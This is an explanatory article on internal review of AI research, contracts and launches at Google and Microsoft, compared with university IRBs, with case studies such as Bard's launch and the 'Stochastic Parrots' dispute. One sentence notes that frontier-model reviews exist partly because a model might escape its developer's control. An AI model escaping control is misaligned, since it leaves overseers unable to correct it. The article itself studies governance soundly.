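# How AI companies review their own research projects and product launches

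## What internal project review is and how it differs from a research ethics board

Internal project review is a company's examination of a specific project, such as a research paper, customer contract, AI model or product feature, before the work goes ahead or reaches the public. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, for example, is an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks as well as answering questions. It can send emails and schedule meetings for its user. Because Cowork acts on the user's behalf, Microsoft's rules called for an extra examination, a Sensitive Uses review, before its launch in spring 2026, according to the company's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026).

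Microsoft wrote the rules for that review and appointed the people who ran it. A university scientist who wants to experiment on people also has to go through a committee review, by an institutional review board (IRB), but the government wrote the rules for IRBs.

### The steps of a review

Companies describe review stages in roughly the same order. Google's *The AI Principles Review Process*, an undated one-page outline, lists the stages in general terms. Microsoft's training page *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* follows a single case, in which a law enforcement agency asked Microsoft for facial recognition to check drivers' identities at traffic stops, speed up check-in at prisons, and verify prisoners as they moved around inside.

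A review begins with intake, the step that brings a project to the reviewers. In the police case, a Microsoft employee entered all three uses into a central submission tool. At Google, any team can ask for advice, and reviewers also look through an ongoing pipeline of research papers and product ideas.

Companies next sort projects by risk, because no committee could discuss them all. Microsoft employees answer a few factual questions about their project, and software then directs them to the requirements for that level of risk. In the year to June 2026, the company received nearly 2,500 generative AI cases and more than 450 Sensitive Uses cases. This early step matters a great deal because a project that looks harmless on the form may never reach a sceptical expert, and the people filling in the form are often the ones who want to release it. Microsoft reports that it has added quality controls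 to catch sorting errors.

During the analysis, reviewers gather facts, weigh likely benefits against likely harms, and look for earlier decisions on similar projects. Google compares its use of precedents to case law. Precedents save time and help reviewers treat similar projects consistently, but an early mistake can also become standard practice.

Reviewers then consult specialists. Google's reviewers consult internal experts in privacy, security and fairness and, if necessary, outside advisers such as human rights experts. At Microsoft, a "Responsible AI Champ", an employee who links staff with the central governance teams, took the police case to a working group of the Aether Committee, an internal body that advises senior leadership.

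Reviewers can approve a project, approve it with conditions, or refuse it. In the police request, Microsoft's working group declined to support the traffic stops because the technology was not yet good enough to prevent serious harm when it misidentified someone. The customer dropped that idea after hearing the objections. The group allowed a trial version for the two uses inside the prison, on the condition that people kept control of the system, the agency trained its staff, and the agency came back to Microsoft before going any further.

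Escalation means passing a hard or disputed case to a more senior person or committee. Microsoft's senior leadership team decides novel, high-impact cases, and a council of senior executives at Google decides cases that might affect several products. The hardest questions therefore go to people who also run the business, and their decisions may become precedents for later cases.

### Papers, contracts, products and models

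What reviewers can usefully do depends on what they are reviewing. With a research paper, the danger is the knowledge itself. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) note in *How to design an AI ethics board* that other people can misuse published findings. A company cannot recall a paper once people have read it, so reviewers have to act before publication.

A customer contract usually involves one buyer and a stated use, so reviewers can negotiate a narrower use or ask the buyer to train its staff. Custom systems for customers made up nearly 30% of Microsoft's Sensitive Uses cases in the year to June 2026.

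A product launch is any release outside the team that built the product, including a limited preview. Launches are harder to control because many people use the product for different purposes. Reviewers control them mostly through safeguards in the product and the pace of the rollout.

Companies review their most advanced models separately because they worry that such a model might help someone carry out a serious cyberattack or build a biological weapon, or might escape its developer's control. Reviewers compare test results with a frontier safety framework, a published policy that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Microsoft has had one since February 2025. At OpenAI, David Robinson helped draft the equivalent document and oversaw safety reports for 12 frontier-model launches before he resigned. In October 2026, The Business Times reported in *‘Time for trial and error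 is over’* his charge that the company was rushing from launch to launch without enough care. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

### How an IRB works

In the United States, the IRB's powers come from the Common Rule, the federal policy on research with human subjects. The text is under *Protection of Human Subjects* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations.

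Scientists must submit research covered by the federal rule for review. A federally supported study that needs review may not begin until the institution has certified that an institutional review board (IRB) approved it. Company employees submit projects because company policy requires it, and the company can change that policy.

The rule also requires an IRB to have at least five members, including one whose main concerns are scientific and one whose main concerns are not. At least one member must be neither affiliated with the institution nor closely related to anyone who is. Members with a conflict of interest in a study may answer questions about it but may not help review it. Google's outline mentions outsiders only as advisers whom the reviewers may choose to consult.

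An IRB can approve a study, require changes or reject it. Approval takes a majority of the members present. A single experienced member may approve a low-risk study, but only a full meeting can reject it. The board must give its reasons for a rejection in writing and let the scientist respond. It can also suspend a study that causes unexpected serious harm or departs from the board's requirements.

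The most important provision is that the institution's own officials, including a university's president, may block a study that the IRB has approved but may not approve one that it has not. In the company procedures above, by contrast, executives can approve a project that is escalated to them.

The other large difference is in record-keeping. An IRB must keep minutes showing how many members voted each way, why the board refused a study or demanded changes, and how it settled disputed points. It must keep the minutes for at least three years, and federal officials may inspect and copy them.

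Federal agencies inspect few IRBs. *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, counted about 2,300 IRBs in the country. The health department's Office for Human Research Protections aimed for three or four routine inspections a year, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees drug trials, averaged 133. Neither agency had assessed how well IRB reviews protect people. Review has also moved away from universities to independent IRBs, which do not belong to the institution doing or sponsoring the research. These boards, partly backed by private equity, reviewed 25% of investigational drug research in 2012 and 48% in 2021. The IRB is a useful comparison for its formal powers, but nobody has shown that those powers produce good decisions.

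An IRB's remit would also suit AI research poorly. Under the Common Rule, an IRB weighs risks to the people in the study but should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. An AI experiment could treat its volunteers well and still produce dangerous knowledge, and that danger would fall outside the board's remit. Schuett and colleagues suggest a committee that works like an IRB but reviews safety and ethics in general.

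### Why most company AI work falls outside the Common Rule

The Common Rule applies only where several conditions hold together, and most AI work at companies fails at least one of them.

The rule's first condition is that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates the research. A company that pays for its own chatbot research normally falls outside the rule, whatever the risk to users. A drug company testing a new medicine is in a different position because the FDA regulates such trials.

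The work must also count as research, which the rule defines as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". This definition depends on the purpose of the work, not on how dangerous it is. A team that tests two versions of a feature to see which one people prefer is trying to improve a product. If the same team sets out to publish a finding about human behaviour, its work comes much closer to the definition, even though the users may experience exactly the same thing.

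The research must also involve a human subject, meaning a living individual from whom the investigator obtains information by intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information the investigator uses. Testing a model on maths problems involves no such person. Training a model on web text is less clear because the text contains many personal details, but the rule exempts secondary research on identifiable information that is publicly available. It also exempts many surveys and interviews, such as those whose records do not reveal who took part.

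Legal scholars noticed the gap well before chatbots. Schroeder (2016) used a Facebook experiment on users' emotions, published in 2014, to argue that partnerships between federally funded bodies and private companies can avoid the oversight that would otherwise apply. In *Beyond the Common Rule*, Polonetsky, Tene and Jerome (2015) wanted clear principles for company data research that existing frameworks do not cover. They feared that uncertainty would push such research out of public view. A company can fill the gap with its own review, but it then decides how strong that review will be.

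### Can the reviewers stop a project?

A company can get credit simply for having reviewers. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), a scorecard of company promises, marked Google as having empowered its trust and safety teams because its Trust and Safety team conducts AI Principles reviews and impact assessments before launch. This shows that the reviews exist, but not whose view prevails when the reviewers disagree with the product team, the people who build or sell the product and want it to go ahead.

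Three further questions apply to every company: can the reviewers stop a project, how independent are they of the product team, and what can outsiders find out about their decisions? The reviewers' authority to stop a project falls into one of four levels.

| Level of authority | What the reviewers can do | What the product team can do if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Give an opinion | Go ahead anyway |
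| Impose conditions | Demand changes, tests or limits | Meet the conditions and go ahead |
| Refuse unless overruled | Stop the project | Ask executives to lift the refusal |
| Refuse finally | Stop the project, with no appeal to executives | Drop the project, or change it and submit it again |

When an IRB rejects a study, its decision is final. An internal company committee's decision can hardly be final, because the company that created the committee can overrule or abolish it. Schuett and colleagues think it is very difficult, if not impossible, to make an internal board's decisions legally binding. A contract can give an outside board binding powers, but the company could still break the contract and accept the consequences. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues knew of only one ethics board with binding powers, Meta's Oversight Board, whose powers covered content on Facebook and Instagram.

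The levels describe formal power, but reviewers can have more or less influence than their level suggests. Advisers have more influence if they can publish their advice or if their resignation would embarrass the company. Conditions can end a project if they are too burdensome to meet. Reviewers with a veto have little influence if they are afraid to use it.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* that ethics review without a veto is mostly symbolic, because completing the paperwork takes the place of changing the decision. They write about military uses of AI and offer little evidence. Their toy model has a chain of *n* actors, each of whom coordinates with probability α. The enforceable share of responsibility is αⁿ⁻¹/*n*, or about 13% with the default values of six actors and α = 0.95. The model sets this share to 100% once a veto exists, so it assumes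 what it was meant to show. The worry about paperwork is still reasonable, and it is a reason to look for projects that reviewers have stopped.

### How independent are they?

Independence has several parts, and a committee can do well on one and badly on another. A reviewer whose boss also runs the product will find it hard to delay it. Pay and promotion can also discourage delays, because a colleague whose launch slipped by three months may later have a say in the reviewer's bonus. Independence also depends on who chooses and removes members. Schuett and colleagues would let a board appoint its own later members and would never let a company remove someone over the substance of a decision. An internal committee has no such protection, because management can disband it at any time.

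The right to submit a case is easier to overlook. If only the product team can send a project to review, it can avoid review by not submitting the project, and reviewers with a final veto would have no chance to use it. A company does better if any employee can raise a case, or if reviewers can open one themselves.

Independence also has drawbacks. Outsiders are freer to object, but they take longer to get information and to learn how the company works. Microsoft's champions work inside the product groups, where they can hear about a project early but also feel the pressure to release it.

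### What can outsiders find out?

A company can disclose its review process, case counts, outcomes and reasons. Google's public outline describes its process, though the page is labeled "Proprietary + Confidential". Microsoft also reports case counts, with more than 1,900 Sensitive Uses submissions since 2019. It breaks down the latest year's cases by type of technology and, for custom systems, by the customer's industry. These figures show how busy the reviewers are, but not whether they rejected any cases.

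Outcomes and reasons are more informative, and the police case includes both. But Microsoft chose that case for a training page, and nobody can calculate a refusal rate from examples the company picked. IRBs are not especially open to the public either. Under the Common Rule, an IRB must give its reasons to the scientist and the institution and let federal inspectors see its minutes, but it has no general duty to publish them. A company that regularly published its refusals and the reasons for them would be more open on this point than the rule requires an IRB to be.

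## Google's AI Principles reviews

Google started reviewing AI projects against written principles after a dispute with its staff. In 2018 thousands of employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme in which Google's AI helped analyse drone footage. Google published its AI Principles that June in response to the backlash, according to a 9to5Google article from the end of the year.

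The 2018 principles had two parts. Seven objectives described the AI that Google wanted to build, which was to be useful to society, tested for safety, free of unfair bias and accountable to people, among other things. A separate list, which appears in full in Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021), set out four kinds of AI that Google would not design or deploy:

- technology likely to cause overall harm (where there was a material risk, Google would go ahead only if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed it)
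- weapons, and other technology whose principal purpose is to injure people or directly help to injure them
- surveillance technology that violates internationally accepted norms
- technology whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

The objectives left a lot to judgement. The exclusions looked firmer, although the one on overall harm still required weighing benefits against risks.

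### How a review worked

The reviewers first identified which principles a project touched, whether its team had asked for advice or the reviewers had found the project themselves. They then estimated the scale, severity and likelihood of the best and worst outcomes, as Google explained in December 2018.

Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) later made this more formal, defining risk as the size of a harm multiplied by its likelihood and frequency. A small error that affects millions of people every day can therefore rank as high as a grave harm that almost never happens. Reviewers start from the risk without safeguards. They also count the harm of not launching, for instance when a tool could help doctors diagnose a disease, though almost any product team can claim some harm of this kind.

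After checking precedents, reviewers decided whether Google should pursue the project. They could also recommend tests for bias and other changes.

Google's reviews had three tiers, with a council of senior executives at the top that decided cases affecting several products. In 2018 Google described the tiers as a responsible innovation team that did the daily work and first assessments, a group of senior experts from across its parent company Alphabet, and the executive council. It did not publish the members' names. By 2021 the product teams had become the bottom tier, because they employed their own specialists in privacy, user experience, and trust and safety. The middle tier contained the central Responsible Innovation team and separate committees for areas such as Google Cloud, hardware and health. The executive council, now named the Advanced Technology Review Council (ATRC), consisted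 of senior product, research and business executives who served in rotation.

Google also announced an outside advisory council to complement its internal reviews (Walker, 2019, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*), but ended it nine days later.

Google completed more than 100 reviews in the first six months. For 2022 it reported the number only as "hundreds", including reviews requested by the teams behind Search, YouTube, Ads and the Assistant. It said that most reviews ended in approval for launch if the team applied the reviewers' suggestions, but it did not say how many projects it refused. The possible outcomes it listed that year ranged from approval, through approval with recommendations, to a more thorough rework. Its earlier outline had only two outcomes, pursuing a project or not pursuing it.

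### Projects that Google held back

The best-known early case concerned facial recognition. Google Cloud's product reviewers proposed not to offer a general-purpose API, a service that customers could have built into their own software and used to match faces for almost any purpose. In 2018 the executive council agreed, saying that Google first had to work through important technology and policy questions. The council advised the team to build narrower tools instead. After several years of work and with the council's approval, Google Cloud released a tightly restricted API that recognises celebrities. Reviewers and executives agreed throughout, so the case does not show whose view would have prevailed in a disagreement.

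Google has told the public much less about text-to-speech, software that reads text aloud in an artificial voice. Google's one-page outline cites it as an example of a decision about whether to pursue a technology, but does not give the outcome, the reasons or who decided. Google gave slightly more detail about research on visual speech recognition, or automated lip-reading. That work went ahead after changes that clarified its benefits as an assistive technology and the limits that would make misuse harder.

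In September 2020 a financial company wanted Google Cloud's help using AI to decide who was creditworthy. Google Cloud expected AI credit scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year and wanted a foothold in it. That October, a committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers, which staff called Lemonaid, voted unanimously against the deal. The committee reasoned that the system would have to learn from past data and could repeat past discrimination against people of colour and other marginalised groups. Reuters learned of the decision from Google's ethics leaders, and Claims Journal ran its report as *Money, Mimicry and Mind Control* (2021).

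Lemonaid had already rejected three similar proposals in the previous year. It now adopted a policy of turning down every deal related to creditworthiness until research on unfair bias had advanced enough. Tracy Pizzo Frey, who sat on two ethics committees at Google Cloud, and her counterpart in sales had both been eager for a general ruling. A clear rule saves a sales team from preparing deals that the committee will refuse.

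In its 2021 update, Google traced the decision further back. A Cloud committee that reviews products had decided against a creditworthiness product in 2019 and confirmed the decision in mid-2020, citing the principle against unfair bias. A second committee, which reviews deals, then looked at several custom projects for individual customers and declined many of them. Google's description of the deal committee differs slightly from the Reuters report. Google says the committee has four senior executives, who must all agree, and that other staff inform their discussions. The 20 people in the Reuters report may include some of those staff. Because approvals and refusals both need all four votes, any one executive can hold up a deal but cannot refuse it alone. On disagreements, Google says only that the committee escalates cases "as needed".

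In 2020 the ATRC held back new services that infer emotions from faces, partly because people in different cultures connect expressions with different feelings. Google Cloud had already offered a tool since 2015 that sorted photos of faces into joy, sorrow, anger and surprise. Another Cloud committee, nicknamed Iced Tea, blocked 13 more emotions planned for the tool, including embarrassment and contentment. In 2021 the committee also began reviewing the original four, with the option of dropping the service altogether.

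When Google reviewed Imagen, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions, reviewers worried about deepfakes, violent images and pornography. Google at first prevented the model from generating people, even in internal tests. The employees who tried it were disappointed, especially because other companies' models had no such limit. Researchers then generated 20,000 artificial faces and found that existing software could pick out the photorealistic ones. Google relaxed the rule to allow people without photorealistic faces.

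Google did not release Imagen to the public in 2022. Early tests had found that the model was biased towards lighter skin and tended to follow Western gender stereotypes when depicting different professions. Google has not said which person or committee made the final decision.

All these accounts come from Google or from interviews with its staff, and they show the company giving up business for good reasons. Jascha Galaski of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe told Reuters that truly transparent and independent company committees would be excellent but were not realistic. Still, Google's committees turned away paying customers several times in a market the company wanted to enter.

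### The Bard launch

The ATRC also considered large language models, the technology behind chatbots. In 2021 it allowed research to continue cautiously, but ruled that Google should not launch any such model without a full AI Principles review. Google was slow to release them. It had judged a chatbot called Meena too risky in 2020. By the end of 2022, a later conversational model, LaMDA, had been through eleven reviews, and outsiders could try it only in experimental applications.

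Google's priorities changed within days of OpenAI releasing ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, wanted a set of AI products ready immediately. Kent Walker, the company's top lawyer, had to persuade the ATRC to give up its usual caution, according to The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023). Jen Gennai, who ran the Responsible Innovation team, attended the meeting. In a recording of her remarks to her staff, she recalled Walker telling the executives that this was the company's priority and that they should "get in line". He also asked for their concerns, and some executives said they would keep to their safety standards.

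Gennai told her team in December 2022 that it might have to compromise. Google scored products on several measures before release. She said child safety still required a score of 100%, but 80 or 85% on fairness might be enough for a launch. Bloomberg reported this in April 2023 after speaking to 18 current and former employees and reading internal documents. Insurance Journal ran the article as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023).

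One employee who tested Google's chatbot, Bard, found that its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash. Another said some of its answers about scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. In February 2023, an employee asked colleagues in an internal message group not to launch Bard, and nearly 7,000 people saw the message.

The following month two of Gennai's reviewers submitted a risk assessment that recommended blocking the launch. People familiar with the process told The New York Times that Gennai removed that recommendation and played down the severity of the risks (*In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, April 2023, carried by Communications Today). Bloomberg's sources likewise said that she overruled the assessment. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March and called it an experiment.

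Gennai disputed this version. She said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks to the list. She told The New York Times that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers were not supposed to say whether it should go ahead. She told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone, and that she had passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited launch with stronger safeguards and disclaimers. Google said it released Bard only as a limited experiment because of the internal debates.

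Both sides agree that Gennai changed the document, that her reviewers' view did not stop the launch, and that a group of executives made the decision. They disagree about whether her edits made the risks look smaller, which nobody can settle without both versions of the assessment.

If she was right about the rules, Google could take away the reviewers' right to recommend against a launch by calling the launch an experiment. The reviewers could then only advise, at the moment when a refusal would have hurt the company most. An assessment with no recommendation also does not seem to be the full review that the ATRC had required for any language model. However, the executives did attach conditions, and some employees told Bloomberg that Google had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

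The reporting on Bard also exposed a weakness in how products entered review. Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary, except for Google Cloud's reviews and the separate review of research papers. Work in sensitive areas such as biometrics or products for children did require a "sensitive topics" review by Gennai's team, but for much of the other work, reviewers relied on product teams to come to them.

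In Fox Business' *Former Google employee*, an anonymous former employee said that teams could refuse when reviewers asked them to test a product, and that reviews had no deadline unless someone pointed out that a launch was coming. Requests arrived through an online form with no alerts, so a case could sit with someone who was out of the office. The former employee also said that some of the people who completed reviews had no technical background, and that employees had to launch products to get promoted. Google replied that these were one person's old claims and did not accurately describe how it launches AI. The details need caution because the source was anonymous, but the complaint about weak powers to require a review fits what the two employees told Bloomberg.

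### Project Nimbus

Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli government under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract announced in 2021. Google's lawyers, policy staff and outside consultants assessed the risks before the company signed. They warned that customers could use Google's services in ways linked to human rights violations, including in the West Bank, according to internal documents that The New York Times described in December 2024. Google has said that the work is not directed at highly sensitive, classified or military tasks relevant to weapons or intelligence services.

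A contract of this kind is hard to catch in an AI Principles review. The weapons exclusion applied to technology whose principal purpose was to injure people. Data storage and image recognition have no such purpose, even when an army uses them. In 2021, Google said that Google Cloud's deal committee reviewed custom AI projects that went beyond its generally available products, so it is unclear whether the committee would review a customer who buys only standard services.

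The lending case was much easier to judge because the customer had named one use, and the committee could ask what would go wrong with it. A government that buys computing for many departments over several years does not have to decide every use in advance. A reviewer can ask for limits in the contract, but Google then has to find out whether the customer follows them.

### The team and the process since 2022

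Google moved the Responsible Innovation team into its Office of Compliance and Integrity in 2022, presenting this as a step towards more centralised governance across its products. In January 2024 Wired reported that Google had split the team up. The former employee in the Fox Business article said that the compliance office and the trust and safety teams had absorbed it, and that both answered to Walker. Walker had also pressed the ATRC to speed up AI launches. The former employee claimed that reviewers' main concern shifted from a model's possible effects on users to its risk to Google's business. Google's denial covered these claims too.

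Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) describes the company's procedure quite differently from its earlier accounts, as a set of launch requirements for models and for the applications built on them. The model requirements cover areas such as training data quality, safety, privacy and documentation. The application requirements depend on the product and its users. For example, a tool that generates audio and video must include a reliable way to mark its output as AI-made, and a product for minors may need parental controls.

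Executives with expertise in responsible AI then hold a "leadership review". They look at the test results, safeguards and risks before deciding on the launch, and Google checks for further problems afterwards. In a filing with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Google (2025) added that independent outside groups test some of its most advanced models using methods they design themselves, and report the results to internal governance groups. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, also has a Responsibility and Safety Council.

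This arrangement could fix one of the faults that employees had described. If requirements follow automatically from the type of product, a team cannot avoid them by not asking for advice. But executives make the launch decision, and Google does not explain what happens when its specialists advise against a launch. Outsiders also learn less about individual decisions than they did from the 2018 and 2021 accounts, which named services that Google had declined to offer. The 2025 report's governance chapter omits the number of reviews, and its case studies of AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of molecules, and Gemma, a family of open models, both concern systems that Google released.

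### What a reviewer can refuse without fixed exclusions

Google revised its AI Principles in February 2025 and dropped the list of applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance. In its report that month, the company explained that AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people every day, and that governments and industry bodies had developed their own frameworks. The central test is now whether the likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. The principles still refer to human oversight and to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

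Suppose a defence ministry asks Google for software that picks out targets in drone footage. Under the 2018 principles, if a reviewer established that the software's principal purpose was to injure people or directly help to injure them, Google had to refuse, whatever the ministry's reasons. Under the 2025 principles, the ministry can argue that more accurate targeting would spare civilians, and the product team can add that a less careful company would otherwise win the contract. The reviewer can still recommend refusing, but now has to persuade colleagues that the benefits are too small or the risks too large.

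The change also affects escalation. Previously, an executive who approved a listed weapon over a reviewer's objection would have broken a published promise, which the employees who had protested against Maven could have quoted. Now an executive can overrule a reviewer by putting more weight on the benefits, without breaking any specific promise. Outsiders would also find the decision harder to challenge, because they would need to see the company's estimates of benefit and harm.

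The old exclusions already required judgment, and reviewers weighed benefits against harms under the one on surveillance. In 2022 Google was still testing a method for deciding which surveillance projects violated "internationally accepted norms". Reviewers asked what the system was for, whether the user was a government, a company or an individual, and which safeguards would limit the harm. They also applied four tests from human rights practice: legitimacy, legality, necessity and proportionality. When they assessed Dynamic World, a dataset that uses satellite images to map how people use land, they concluded that its social benefits outweighed the potential for harm.

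The best-documented refusals did not depend on the list either. The lending committee relied on the objective of avoiding unfair bias, the facial recognition decision was based on unresolved technical and policy questions, and the emotion ruling was based on cultural differences in how people read faces. A reviewer could make all three arguments under the 2025 test. The change matters most for military and surveillance work, where a customer can usually claim a large public benefit. A reviewer could once have refused such work without disputing that claim.

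## Google's review of its own research papers

Google's scientists also need the company's approval before they publish a paper. A paper can give a competitor a useful technique or reveal to customers that a Google product has a serious flaw.

### What the reviewers look for

Google's standard review checks papers for problems such as leaked trade secrets, current and former employees told Reuters reporters Dave and Dastin in 2020. Lawyers look for legal risk. For example, if a paper states that a Google system copied a copyrighted book, the publisher could quote the paper in court. Public relations staff consider the company's reputation. Reviewers may also hold back a method that would help criminals.

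Checking papers for potential misuse protects the public, while the other checks mainly protect the company. These aims often lead to the same decision. If a paper explained how to break into Gmail, Google and its users would both want the flaw fixed before publication. The aims conflict when a paper warns that a product treats some people unfairly, because the warning helps users but may hurt the company. An ethics reviewer would consider how much people need the information, but a reviewer who also has to protect the brand has a reason to tone down the warning.

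Google managers held up the company's first paper on fairness in machine learning, published in 2016, for months while they debated whether to discuss discrimination by software at all, according to *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021). Microsoft gave its researchers more freedom. In 2018 Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, helped show that face analysis software from Microsoft and other companies was highly inaccurate for Black women. A product manager questioned her about the study, but the research lab then promoted press coverage of it on its homepage.

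### What "Stochastic Parrots" argued

Gebru moved to Google in 2018 and led its Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. In 2020, she and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, started a paper on large language models. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) reviewed earlier research and reported no new experiments. The title compares a language model to a parrot because both repeat patterns of words without understanding them.

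Language models were growing quickly. Google's BERT, from 2019, had 340 million parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training, and was trained on 16 gigabytes of text. Google's Switch-C, from 2021, had 1.57 trillion parameters and was trained on 745 gigabytes.

Bender and colleagues first looked at the energy used to train language models. They cited an estimate that one training procedure, which included an automated search for the best model design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about five tonnes a year for an average person. They argued that climate change would hurt poor communities most, though few of the models worked in those communities' languages.

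They also argued that more text does not guarantee more points of view, because young people and rich countries produce a disproportionate share of what is online. Developers cannot check such large collections for racist or sexist material, so the paper recommended collecting only as much text as a team can document. Finally, readers tend to assume fluent text has a meaning behind it. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) recounts an example from the paper in which Facebook mistranslated a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them", and the police arrested him.

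None of this was especially radical, and one academic who saw the submitted paper called it "middle of the road". But BERT already helped run Google's search engine, and the company was building more powerful successors.

### The order to withdraw the paper

Gebru told several people at Google about the project. In October 2020 she mentioned it to Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division, who replied that he would learn from reading it. She submitted the paper for internal review on 7 October and received approval a day later, according to Vice. In a letter described by VentureBeat (2020), employees who supported her said the paper was approved in September. They also said that her manager, Samy Bengio, was one of the people who approved it and that nearly 30 colleagues had assessed it.

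On 19 November Megan Kacholia, a vice president in the research division, called Gebru to a video meeting at short notice. Kacholia told her to withdraw the paper or remove the Google authors' names by 27 November. Gebru recalls Kacholia saying that product leaders and others inside the company had found the work unacceptable.

Kacholia gave Bengio a document listing the objections but told him to read it to Gebru, not send it to her. An IRB would have had to give Gebru its objections in writing. According to Gebru's memory and notes, the objections were that the paper treated its subjects "casually" and was too bleak. The document also claimed that Google had designed all its own uses of language models to avoid the problems. Gebru wrote a six-page reply asking how she could revise the paper. Kacholia answered by asking her to confirm that she had withdrawn it or taken the names off.

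On 1 December Gebru offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more open process for later papers. Otherwise, she said, she would leave once her team was stable. She also emailed a staff list for women and their allies, accusing Google of "silencing marginalized voices" and urging colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity, because nobody acted on them. Kacholia ended her employment the next day.

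The conference accepted the paper nine days later, according to Science for the People's *Stochastic Parrots*. The published version lists four names, including "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Bender's 2021 slides, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, credit Margaret Mitchell and three other collaborators, all members of Gebru's team at Google. Mitchell said Google had ordered her name removed. Google fired her in February 2021 for moving confidential files out of the company. She said she had acted to raise concerns about discrimination and Gebru's dismissal.

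### Gebru's account and Dean's

Dean gave his version of events in an email to staff. Platformer published it, along with Gebru's message to the staff list, in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. Dean and Gebru disagree about the review, the quality of the paper and how she came to leave.

Dean wrote that the authors had shared the paper only a day before the conference deadline, although Google required two weeks, and had submitted it without waiting for comments. Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the project before she began writing, and that in two months they had only asked for updates. The employees' letter cited internal data showing that most reviews took place just before the deadline and 41% after it. Both sides could be right about the dates, but if the letter's figures are correct, Google held this paper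 to a rule it usually ignored.

Dean also said the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication" because it left out newer work on making models more efficient and less biased. MIT Technology Review read the draft, which had 128 references, and found that it mentioned work of both kinds but argued that this work had not gone far enough. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. In February 2021 Dean said that the paper used environmental data that was wrong "by close to a factor of a hundred", but Gebru stood by the citation.

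An error of that size would matter, but authors can correct a number, and Gebru had asked what to change. Removing the Google employees' names would have protected the company's reputation by keeping it from appearing to endorse a paper it considered wrong. That is a reasonable thing for a company to want, and it left Bender free to publish, but it would not have corrected any errors for readers.

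Dean said that Google had accepted Gebru's resignation, but Gebru said that Google had fired her. She had offered to leave at a later date if the company refused her conditions. Kacholia told her by email that her employment should end sooner, partly because of her message to the staff list. Google therefore chose the date and gave its own reason, which is closer to a dismissal than Dean's wording suggests.

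Dean wrote that he and Kacholia had made the final decision on the paper after a "cross functional team", which he did not name, reviewed it. Google later said that managers had been guarded about the feedback because they feared Gebru would spread it around the company. Simonite could not establish who first objected, so outsiders cannot tell how much influence the product leaders had. Google's executives were able to keep their researchers' names off a paper about the risks of language models, but the reviewers who objected to Bard could not stop its launch.

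### The "sensitive topics" review

Three weeks after Gebru left, Reuters revealed that Google had added another stage to its paper reviews that year (carried by Insurance Journal as *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’*, 2020). The new stage required researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations teams before starting work on certain subjects. Employees said the policy dated from June.

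The list had dozens of entries. It included:

- analysing faces or emotions, and sorting people by race, gender or political affiliation
- bias in Google's own services, and systems that recommend content
- China, Iran, Israel, religion and COVID-19
- the oil industry, insurance, telecoms, home security, location data and self-driving vehicles

Some of this research could plainly hurt people, but research on the oil industry or telecoms seems to pose a risk mostly to Google's business and political relationships. Reuters could not determine whether "Stochastic Parrots" had gone through this review.

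Reuters found that Google had asked researchers not to show its technology in a bad light in at least three papers. One was about recommendation systems such as YouTube's. A senior manager told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone" but added that they need not hide the real challenges. The authors removed every reference to Google products. Their draft had warned that the technology could promote disinformation and political polarisation, while the published paper says it can promote accurate information and fairness. In another paper, on understanding foreign languages, the authors softened a remark about mistakes by Google Translate.

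The best-documented edits are to a paper showing that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. The authors and reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails about it. *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt* (Dastin and Dave, 2021) quotes an email that Nicholas Carlini, one of the authors, later sent to hundreds of colleagues. He wrote that lawyers had changed "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks", and had made the authors delete mentions of Google's technology and the finding about copyright. Google denied trying to control the tone. It said it had no objection to the subject, but that the paper had used some legal terms inaccurately.

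Google announced changes in February 2021. Dean told a staff meeting that the sensitive topics review "is and was confusing" and asked Zoubin Ghahramani, a senior research director, to clarify the rules. By the end of June, Google planned to use a questionnaire to assess each project's risk and help scientists through the process. Most papers would by then need no extra vetting. Marian Croak, a vice president and member of the ATRC, took charge of ten teams working on responsible AI. Kacholia no longer oversaw these researchers, according to Fortune (2021).

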